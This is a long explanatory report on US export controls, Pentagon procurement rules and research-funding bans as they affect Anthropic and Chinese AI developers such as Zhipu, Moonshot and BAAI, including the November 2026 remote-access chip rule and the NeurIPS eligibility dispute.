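Federal agencies reacted within hours of the President's order. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Treasury, the State Department and others cut off access over the following days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

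Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That estimate includes Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which never lawfully took effect, so the section 4713 exclusion alone should cost much less. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force for most of the period.

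Sources conflict on whether the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that it did so after the designation, but the government argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Huamani reports that the September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar it from defense work.

Contractors had to work out which of their products contained Claude or depended on code it had helped write. Trade associations told Lin of terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "no clear guidance" on work that Anthropic's models had already assisted. Their members also feared that the Pentagon could do the same to them. The Justice Department's assurances would have eased some of these concerns, but it gave them in litigation, after contractors had begun to pull back, and they covered only section 3252.

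The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gave rival suppliers an opening. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and hours after the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". It is unclear how much business moved to competitors, and the one documented switch, for the Food and Drug Administration, wasn't military. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

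Parts of the government were still willing to deal with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. These dealings undercut the claim that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models. They weaken the narrower claim that the Pentagon needs suppliers who accept its terms less, because an agency can want one model for defensive security work and still refuse to depend on another in combat.

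On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

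In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on 20 November, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote, so the section 4713 designation remained in force. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

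## What a listing cuts off in chips, computing power and models, and what it leaves open

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic limits who may use the company's models. An Entity List entry instead limits what people may send to the listed developer and leaves them free to use what it makes. A supplier needs a license to send Zhipu an American office server, but an American company needs no approval to download Zhipu's newest open-weight model. Other rules close some of these gaps, and most of those rules apply to Chinese developers whether or not they are on a list.

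### Chips and software

Every Chinese developer faces much the same restriction on buying the most advanced chips, whether or not it is listed. Since November 2023 BIS has required a license for sales of these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China. The requirement later became part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing chips worldwide. Exporters had reason to doubt that it still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that plan. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* (2026) reports that BIS has confirmed it does.

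According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), exporters must trace their customers' ultimate owners wherever those customers operate. A Chinese developer's data center in Malaysia therefore needs a license for its chips, as one in Beijing would. But BIS told data centers that might already have received chips without the right license that they could keep using them until further notice.

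A listing mainly changes how BIS judges an application for these chips. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, if the seller meets certain conditions. A listed company still faces any presumption of denial in its Entity List entry. Moonshot, which is not listed, therefore has some chance of receiving H200s under license, while Zhipu, which is listed, has little. The size of Moonshot's advantage depends on how many licenses BIS grants for sales to unlisted companies.

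The listing matters more for ordinary goods, such as desktop computers and network switches. A supplier can usually send these to an unlisted company in Beijing without a license, but not to Zhipu if its entry has the usual scope. Zhipu still owns the servers it lawfully bought before January 2025, but the supplier now needs a license to send spare parts or an unpublished software update for them. Someone who willfully breaks these rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

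The EAR don't cover published software, meaning software that anyone may obtain and pass on, so Zhipu can keep using PyTorch, the open-source library that most AI developers build their models with. Commercial chip-design programs are not published, and a vendor needs a license to supply them to Zhipu.

Developers that design their own chips also depend on foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries with footnote 4, which extends a listing to certain foreign-made items. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that foundries then needed a license to send those companies the chips they had made for them. BAAI's entry has the same footnote, but Zhipu's does not. This difference probably matters mostly for less advanced items,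 because a separate rule already covers foreign-made advanced chips for any destination.

### Rented computing power

A developer can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time on them in someone else's data center and controlling them over the internet. For nearly 18 years, US export rules did not cover this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, while a cloud customer receives a service and the chips stay where they are.

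BIS took a similar view of programs that run on a server in the United States. Remote use by foreign customers was not an export as long as they could not download the program and did not receive any code, software license key or controlled technology.

A company on the Entity List could rent the same cluster as an unlisted one, on the same terms, because a listing adds a license requirement to items subject to the EAR, and a rented calculation was not such an item. Some dangerous uses were exceptions, since US persons need a license to support foreign work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence, even if they export nothing. The listing could also apply if the developer did more than rent, for example by paying for American servers in someone else's data center.

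### The computing rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with its rule of 19 November 2026, which requires a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places the control on the chips inside the data center, without declaring that renting out a computer is an export. Suppliers need a license only if they know that the chips will serve such customers. The rule also covers indirect access and uses the headquarters test, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Dubai counts as Chinese.

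If a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, because American chips remain subject to the EAR after sale. The owner or operator then needs the license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside a foreign-made machine, however small a part they make up.

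The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), counted within one data center or across several that operators have linked to work as a whole. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. About 760 H100s reach the threshold.

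That is a small cluster by 2026 standards, but still a useful one. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same run would take about five months on 760 H800s. The rule's wording also seems to let a Chinese developer rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centers, although splitting one large training run between them would be difficult. The rule should therefore hamper training the largest models much more than running experiments.

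BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

That deadline is one of the more disputed parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a fair complaint if BIS punished them for those rentals.

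The rule seems to leave out data centers in the United States, including those that Chinese developers use remotely. Its stated purpose concerns foreign data centers, and an American company that buys chips for a data center in Virginia does not export them. The EAR use "transfer (in-country)" only for changes of user or use inside a foreign country.

BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Outside authorship may matter when BIS officials interpret the rule's wording in individual applications. China's commerce ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if Washington acted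 unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The computing rule covers a category of companies, while an Entity List entry covers a company by name.

| | Entity List entry | Computing rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | A party that BIS has named | Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau |
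| What the government has to establish | Reasonable cause to believe that the party acts against US interests or might | Where the headquarters is |
| What needs a license | Usually every item subject to the EAR | Advanced chips for data centers that serve such companies above the threshold |
| Usual review policy | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| How a company gets out | Unanimous vote of the End-User Review Committee | Move its headquarters and ownership, or rent less |

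Because the rule covers a category, BIS does not have to find each Chinese developer, gather evidence about it and put it to a vote, and a developer gains nothing by changing its name. Zhipu and Moonshot now face the same limit on rented computing, although BIS has listed only one of them. But a Chinese company using AI to design medicines falls under the same rule as a laboratory that works for the army, and BIS can tell them apart only when someone applies for a license. The rule also shifts much of the work to data center operators, who must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

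BIS still needs the Entity List to enforce controls on the category. It has no inspectors in most foreign data centers, and a foreign operator that already has its chips may not fear an American license requirement. The rule therefore warns that BIS may list foreign parties involved in evading it, which would cut them off from American goods in general.

### American models over the internet

A listed developer might also want to use American models, either for its own work or to train its own models on their answers. The listing does little to prevent this. When a customer sends a question through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, the model's weights stay on the American company's servers. Under BIS's position on hosted software, this kind of access is generally not an export.

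Coding makes this less certain, because BIS assumed that the remote user would receive no code, and writing code is now one of the main uses of AI models. If Zhipu asked an American model for a training script and received it, BIS could argue that the American company had sent unpublished software to a listed party. The company could answer that the script was the output of a service, like the result of a calculation run on rented computers. BIS's position on cloud computing long predates models that can write programs on request, and it does not settle which argument is right. A cautious compliance lawyer would probably advise the company to refuse such a customer.

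In practice, the company's own terms are usually what keeps the customer out. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. OpenAI's list of countries and territories where customers may use its API does not include mainland China or Hong Kong. In June 2024 it told developers it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July.

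Companies using these two approaches could treat the same customer differently. Apex would pass a test based only on location because it is in Singapore, a country that OpenAI supports, but it would fail Anthropic's ownership test because it is an Alibaba subsidiary.

Neither company's rule depends on whether the customer is on a government list. The companies can change these terms at any time, and a customer that breaks them mainly risks losing its account. To enforce the terms, a company also has to find out who its customers are. If the White House official who accused Moonshot of distilling American models in July 2026 was right, the terms did not keep Moonshot out.

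Closed models' weights are unpublished, so an American company would need a license to send them to Zhipu. BIS tried to control closed weights more widely in January 2025, when its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put those of certain advanced models on its control list. It never enforced that rule, and it formally removed the control in November 2026. An unlisted Chinese company could now presumably receive such weights without a license, unless the intended use triggered another control. The listing therefore makes a legal difference for closed weights, though American developers have strong commercial reasons not to give them to any competitor.

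### Using a listed developer's models

Downloading a listed company's open-weight model is generally lawful, because the downloader supplies nothing to the company. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to take and pass on are outside the EAR, as published software is, so a user can modify the model, build a product on it and send copies to customers abroad. Even the January 2025 control applied only to closed weights. Zhipu's listing therefore does not limit the spread of its latest open-weight model, whose hacking abilities worried American officials in September 2026.

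An engineer who pastes an unpublished chip design into the chat window of Zhipu's own online service is sending technology to a listed company and needs a license. Someone who runs the same model from downloaded weights on a private computer sends nothing to Zhipu.

### Section 1532 and the No Adversarial AI Act

The Pentagon and its contractors face further limits. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and bans contractors from using it in their contract work. The term covers AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, and AI from entities that High Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20 percent of. The ban applies to DeepSeek even though the administration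 held back its Entity List designation. Because Congress named the company in the statute, no committee had to vote and no agency had to produce evidence.

Section 1532 treats listed companies more loosely. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as "an entity that produces or provides artificial intelligence models or applications" and that meets at least one of these conditions:

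- it is on the Consolidated Screening List, the government's combined register of restricted parties, which includes the Entity List
- it is on "the civil-military fusion list maintained under section 1260H"
- it "is domiciled in a covered nation"
- it "is subject to unmitigated foreign ownership, control, or influence by a covered nation", as the Secretary determines

The covered nations are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot would all qualify because they are domiciled in China, whether or not they were on any list. The two conditions about lists matter mainly for companies based elsewhere, such as a listed AI provider in Singapore.

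Contractors have to stop using a covered company's AI in their contract work only if the Secretary issues guidance removing it from the department's systems. Congress told him only to "consider issuing" that guidance, which can reach only AI from a company that he has found to pose a risk to national security. The statute is therefore narrower than some descriptions of it. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as prohibiting systems from covered nations in general, and some legal summaries treat listed companies' models as already off limits to contractors. A contractor that wants to use Alibaba's Qwen has to check whether the Secretary has acted against Alibaba's AI, because a 1260H listing alone does not ban it.

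The Secretary can waive any of these bans case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and similar purposes, or for mission-critical work. Another section of the same law requires the Director of National Intelligence to have DeepSeek removed from intelligence agencies' systems.

The DeepSeek ban covers DeepSeek's AI and any "successor" AI that DeepSeek develops, but it is unclear how it applies to models that others derive from DeepSeek's. If an American company retrains DeepSeek's open weights on its own data and sells the result, the new model has an American developer but is still mostly DeepSeek's work. A contractor would be wise to assume that the ban covers it.

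The No Adversarial AI Act would go further and cover the whole federal executive branch. A bipartisan group of lawmakers, including John Moolenaar, introduced it in June 2025. A federal procurement council would publish a list of AI models from foreign adversaries and update it every 180 days, and agencies could not buy or use those models, with limited exceptions. A company could get off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controls it, a much clearer removal process than the Entity List offers. The bill does not appear to have become law. If it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

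### One laboratory's dealings with Zhipu

Suppose an AI laboratory in Boston has five kinds of dealings with Zhipu.

A laboratory needs no license to download Zhipu's open weights, because it is receiving published material and sending nothing. If it also has a Pentagon contract, it must check whether the Secretary has issued guidance against Zhipu's AI before using the model in that work.

Suppose engineers at a US laboratory find an error in Zhipu's code and email a correction to Beijing. The correction is unpublished software from the United States, so it is subject to the Export Administration Regulations. It is probably too ordinary to be on the Commerce Control List, so the engineers could email it to Moonshot, which is not listed, without a license. They need a license to send it to Zhipu because Zhipu is on the Entity List, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will presume that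 it should refuse. If they posted the correction on a public website, they would not need a license, because it would count as published.

Someone who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model normally warns the developer privately before disclosing the flaw publicly. If the warning contains unpublished technical details, the listing seems to require a license to send it privately but not to publish it.

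If the laboratory sells Zhipu processors, the listing applies to every processor that is subject to the EAR. The laboratory would need a license for a few H200s even without the listing, because Zhipu's headquarters is in Beijing, but the listing makes refusal more likely. For ordinary office computers, the listing is usually the only reason the laboratory needs a license.

**It rents Zhipu a cluster.** The listing does not cover the rental itself, so whether the laboratory needs a license depends on the cluster's location and size. If it rents out 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, it needs a license under the November rule because their combined TPP, about 15.8 million, is above the threshold. It would need the same license to rent them to Moonshot. With 500 H100s, the total is about 7.9 million, and it needs no license under that rule unless the data center is linked to others that bring the total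 over the threshold. If the cluster is in Boston, neither the listing nor the November rule seems to apply. But the laboratory must not let Zhipu download unpublished software from the cluster or send it a license key, since either could be an export to a listed company.

When a laboratory answers Zhipu's API calls, the listing probably does not apply if the model summarizes documents or answers general questions, because Zhipu never receives the model. If the model writes software for Zhipu or explains unpublished technology to it, the laboratory may be exporting to a listed party. The laboratory can avoid the question by refusing Zhipu as a customer under its own terms, which it could do even if Zhipu were not listed.

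## How listing affects research collaboration

A researcher in Boston can write a paper with a colleague at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is on the Entity List, without an export license as long as they intend to publish what they exchange. But American research funders have started to impose their own bans based on the lists, and universities and conference organizers often avoid listed institutions even when no law requires it.

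### Published research and deemed exports

The EAR does not cover published information or software, whether it appears in a journal, on a public website or at an open conference. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that authors send to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers or organizers of an open conference, if they intend to make it public on acceptance.

The EAR also exclude technology and software that come out of "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily shared widely and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. Both exclusions still apply after an entity is listed.

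The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a chipmaker gives a university confidential design files for a project, the university can't share them with BAAI on the grounds that it will publish its findings. The exclusion doesn't cover equipment either, so lending BAAI a server for a joint experiment requires a license.

The EAR also apply inside American laboratories. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export", which the rules treat as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston can work on ordinary unpublished training code, because that code generally needs no license for China. Unless she is a US permanent resident, the university would need a license to show her controlled data on chip manufacturing.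 If she is a visiting employee of BAAI, even the ordinary code is a problem, because giving it to her probably counts as giving it to BAAI.

| Activity with a listed institute | Needs no license | Needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | Exchanging drafts, data and code that the authors intend to publish | Letting the listed co-author use a private code base |
| Peer review | Reviewing the institute's papers, or sending its staff manuscripts to review | Giving a reviewer technical files that nobody intends to publish |
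| Visit | Giving a talk there on published work | Showing a visiting employee unpublished designs; leaving a computer behind |
| Safety testing | Downloading the institute's open-weight model, testing it and publishing the results | Sending the institute secret test software |

Safety testing is less likely than most AI research to qualify for the exclusions. Testers often keep their questions secret, because a developer could train a model on published ones and because questions about pathogens or hacking might help an attacker. Neither exclusion covers a test that nobody will publish. An American laboratory that wanted BAAI to run such a test on an unreleased BAAI model would probably need a license, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. The laboratory could instead ask BAAI for access to the model, run the test itself and send back a score, which reveals much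 less than the questions would.

### Conferences and journals

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering society based in New York, publishes many of the main journals in electronics and computing. Within two weeks of BIS putting Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, IEEE told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors, presumably because reviewers read technical material before publication. Huawei staff could still submit papers. A Peking University professor, Zhang Haixia, resigned from IEEE editorial boards in protest, and the China Computer Federation suspended its ties with IEEE's communications society. On 2 June IEEE lifted the limits, saying that the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied to its publishing.

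Treasury sanctions are a more serious problem for publishers because they can cover services such as editing. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) notes that the Treasury once ruled that journals needed its permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The Treasury reversed that ruling in 2004, so IEEE journals could go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

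In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI research meetings, went much further than IEEE had. NeurIPS, whose foundation is based in California, had previously refused submissions only from parties on the Treasury's list of specially designated nationals, Reuters reported. In the handbook it released on 23 March, NeurIPS said that it could not provide "peer review, editing, and publishing" to sanctioned organizations, and linked to a database much broader than the Treasury's list.

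Accounts differ on which database it was. A Wired report, *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, describes one that included the Entity List, while The Transmitter identifies it as the Treasury's search tool. Either would have excluded Megvii and CloudWalk, which are on both the Entity List and a Treasury list. Only the database Wired describes would have excluded BAAI, which is on the Entity List but not the Treasury list.

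The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March. According to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026), the federation urged Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS or submitting papers to it, and threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues. Some researchers outside China also refused to review.

NeurIPS apologized on 27 March. On its *2026 Conference* page (2026), it blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said there was "never an intention to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". The organizers replaced the link and said that they welcomed "all compliant institutions and individuals". The current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) covers institutional eligibility in a single line that refers readers to State Department guidelines, so an author at a listed institute would still be wise to ask the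 organizers.

The Chinese measures outlasted the American one. On the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer fund scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, or recognise papers accepted there. Huanqiu adds that the association would still credit such a paper if the relevant Chinese society evaluated it separately. Three weeks later, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quoted a Chinese scientist who had helped run the paper selection in earlier years as saying that many of his peers would not submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. By then the pressure on them to stay away came mainly from Beijing.

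Organizers have reasons to be overcautious. A willful violation can bring prison and heavy fines, legal advice costs money, and a needless exclusion mostly hurts the people excluded. IEEE and NeurIPS reversed their restrictions within days because thousands of researchers could see the rules and object to them. A professor's private decision not to invite someone doesn't face the same public objection. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people now worry about whether to give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university, whose research is all in the public domain, said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

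### The section 1286 list and research money

The Pentagon keeps a list aimed at academic ties. Section 1286 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 requires the department to name foreign institutions that engage in "problematic activities", such as putting US-funded research at risk of misappropriation. The compliance data firm Kharon counts 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran on the latest version, released in July 2026, including three newly added Chinese universities, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong.

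For years the Section 1286 list was mostly a warning. The Association of American Universities' summary *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024) reports that Congress then barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver. The ban took effect in fiscal 2026. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, it also covers the institutions' employees and the use of their equipment. The published-research exclusion does not help, because the ban applies to open, publishable work.

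Congress extended the ban for one year in the next defense act. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that negotiators dropped two harsher proposals. One would have barred universities with Pentagon research money from contracts with covered nations, and the other would have barred lead researchers on defense projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years. Academic groups supported the extension in a letter published by the veterinary colleges' association AAVMC (2025), perhaps partly because the alternatives were harsher.

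Universities have since ended more foreign relationships than the ban required. The Pentagon audited 30 universities and announced in October 2026 that all had dealt with their ties to listed institutions. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 actions to end relationships, including some "precautionary" ones involving institutions that are not on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities for doing more than the minimum required. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) says higher education groups had opposed the audits. China's commerce ministry said the measures coerce American institutions into "taking sides" and would slow American science too, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026).

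The audit total doesn't show how much research stopped, because a university might count a dormant exchange agreement and an active joint laboratory as one action each.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, announced a broader ban on 8 July 2026. It plans to forbid using its money for research with anyone on 12 government lists, including the Entity List, the 1260H list and the 1286 list. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that the agency had previously weighed such projects case by case. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, called the ban "commendable and commonsense". *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), in China's official Science and Technology Daily, criticized it. The Society of Environmental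 Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* quotes a report in Science that the ban covers "nearly all Chinese research institutions". That may be too strong, since the 1286 list names only one center at Tsinghua, not the whole university.

The NSF did not define "collaboration", which the law firm Steptoe thinks could cover joint publications, visiting scholars and data sharing (*New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, 2026). Senior staff on a grant could not hold a post at a listed institution or take research support from one. Universities would have to certify compliance, and a knowingly false certification could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. The agency gave no start date beyond fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, but the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page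 tells researchers that it has already begun to apply the restrictions.

The lists were not written to limit research collaboration, but compliance staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) point out that funders can add their own restrictions to those that come with each list. The End-User Review Committee listed BAAI to control what suppliers send it. Under the NSF's ban, that listing would also limit joint papers, which the export rules do not restrict.

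### Measuring the effect on joint papers

US-China co-authorship in AI has fallen, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from listing. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of journals and conference papers. According to The Wire China, she found that US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has declined in recent years.

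The timing fits a listing effect, since BIS listed Huawei and four of China's best-known AI companies in 2019, but it fits other explanations just as well. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, began in late 2018. Visa restrictions tightened, and the pandemic stopped most travel in 2020. If Chinese researchers write many more papers among themselves, the share of their papers written with Americans can also fall without any partnership ending. Authors in China accounted for 40 percent of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society, published last year, double their share in 2020.

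To isolate the effect of listing, a study would have to compare listed institutes with similar unlisted ones over the same years. Suppose a listed institute's joint papers with Americans fall from 200 to 120, or 40 percent, while those at similar unlisted institutes fall by 30 percent. Without the listing, the institute would probably have had about 140. The listing would then account for about 20 of the 80 lost papers, and the general decline in collaboration for the other 60.

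Even comparing listed institutes with unlisted ones could misstate the effect of listing. BIS chooses institutes that it suspects of military ties, and American partners may already have been leaving them. Many Chinese researchers also hold two posts and can drop the listed one from their bylines, so a partnership can appear to have ended when it hasn't. Both problems would make the effect look too large. If a listing also frightens Americans away from unlisted institutes, as the professors' comments suggest, the comparison would make the effect look too small.

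Ruixue Jia and colleagues made a similar comparison in a 2024 paper on the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The agency began investigating its grantees' foreign ties in 2018. Among more than 100,000 scientists, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive relative to those who had worked with partners in other countries. This is better evidence than a national trend that government scrutiny harms research, but it concerns investigations in medicine, not listings in AI.

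### BAAI and work on AI safety

BAAI is an awkward case because it takes part in international work on AI safety. In March 2024 it hosted a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The meeting produced a statement on "red lines" for AI, such as systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, and the signatories included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. BIS put BAAI on the Entity List a year later, citing its work on AI models and chips for defense. Bengio still spoke at BAAI's annual conference that June.

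The listing did not prohibit his talk and would not prohibit an American from giving one. Americans can also sign joint statements with BAAI's staff, publish with them and test BAAI's open models. Unless BIS grants a license, the listing stops the supply of American servers, unpublished code and secret tests to BAAI. Much safety work could continue within those limits, but joint testing of unreleased models would be difficult. A British team could send BAAI a secret test that the team had written itself, because the EAR would not cover a test with no American content or origin.

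An American researcher's position depends more on who funds the work. BAAI isn't on the 1286 list, so the Pentagon's statutory funding ban does not cover it, although the Department of War says Under Secretary Emil Michael has set stricter requirements for protecting fundamental research. The NSF's ban would cover BAAI because it is on the Entity List. A professor could then not use an NSF grant for a joint safety paper with BAAI, but a colleague with private foundation money could legally write the same paper.

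The 1286 list includes Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held unofficial talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Joining such talks is not obviously research, but the Department of War warns that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution "constitutes a compliance risk", and it requires researchers to disclose all such affiliations. A cautious university lawyer could easily advise a professor with Pentagon funding not to take part. The University of Illinois already tells its researchers to use "extreme caution" even with informal collaborations.

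That caution is reasonable, because joint work teaches skills that no license requirement covers, and BAAI may carry them into defense projects. But Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers also learn from Chinese ones, and that separation would be "a massive loss". The balance of risk and benefit probably differs by subject. American researchers have more to gain if BAAI learns to test models for dangerous abilities than if it learns to train stronger ones, but a ban on all projects with a listed institute covers both kinds of work.

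Congress may settle what counts as collaboration. Companion House and Senate bills would bar federally funded research with listed entities. Under the Senate bill, collaboration includes co-authorship, shared data and software, visiting appointments, joint supervision of students, and anything else agency heads consider collaboration. Like the No Adversarial AI Act, the bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them.

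## Subsidiaries, renamed firms and front companies

When BIS adds a company to the Entity List, the restrictions cover that company and its branches in the same country. They do not cover a legally separate subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS lists it too. This "legally distinct" standard has applied for as long as AI developers have been on the list, except for six weeks in autumn 2025.

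A branch is only an office of its parent, so a supplier who ships a server to a listed company's Shenzhen branch has shipped it to the listed company, even if the branch trades under another name. A listed company's subsidiary owns its own property and signs its own contracts, so a supplier can usually send it ordinary American goods without a license.

The gap matters less for advanced AI chips, because exporters already need a license to sell them to any company with a Chinese parent. A listed developer's subsidiary could still ask for case-by-case review of a chip like Nvidia's H200, while its parent would face a presumption of denial. BIS would presumably look closely at who owned the applicant.

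### Buying for itself or for the parent

A subsidiary may lawfully buy goods for its own business, but a supplier needs a license whenever a listed company, such as the subsidiary's parent, is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. If the parent is the end user, an unlicensed sale is illegal even when the order doesn't name the parent. A subsidiary that buys servers for itself and later transfers them to its listed parent needs a license for that transfer.

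AI development makes it harder to distinguish a sale to a subsidiary from a sale to its listed parent. A subsidiary could keep the servers in its own building while the parent's engineers train models on them over a network. BIS's old position on cloud computing suggests that the parent never receives the servers, but a cautious seller who knew of the plan would apply for a license.

A front company hides the real buyer. It may have no visible connection to the listed company, so the order looks ordinary to the seller. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a group of firms that BIS listed in October 2024 for acting as fronts or procurement agents for the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, a Pakistani body. BIS said that the organization had used other companies to buy American goods for Pakistan's Air Weapons Complex, "disguising" who would use them and for what. BIS had listed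 the organization itself in 2014 and was still adding its helpers ten years later.

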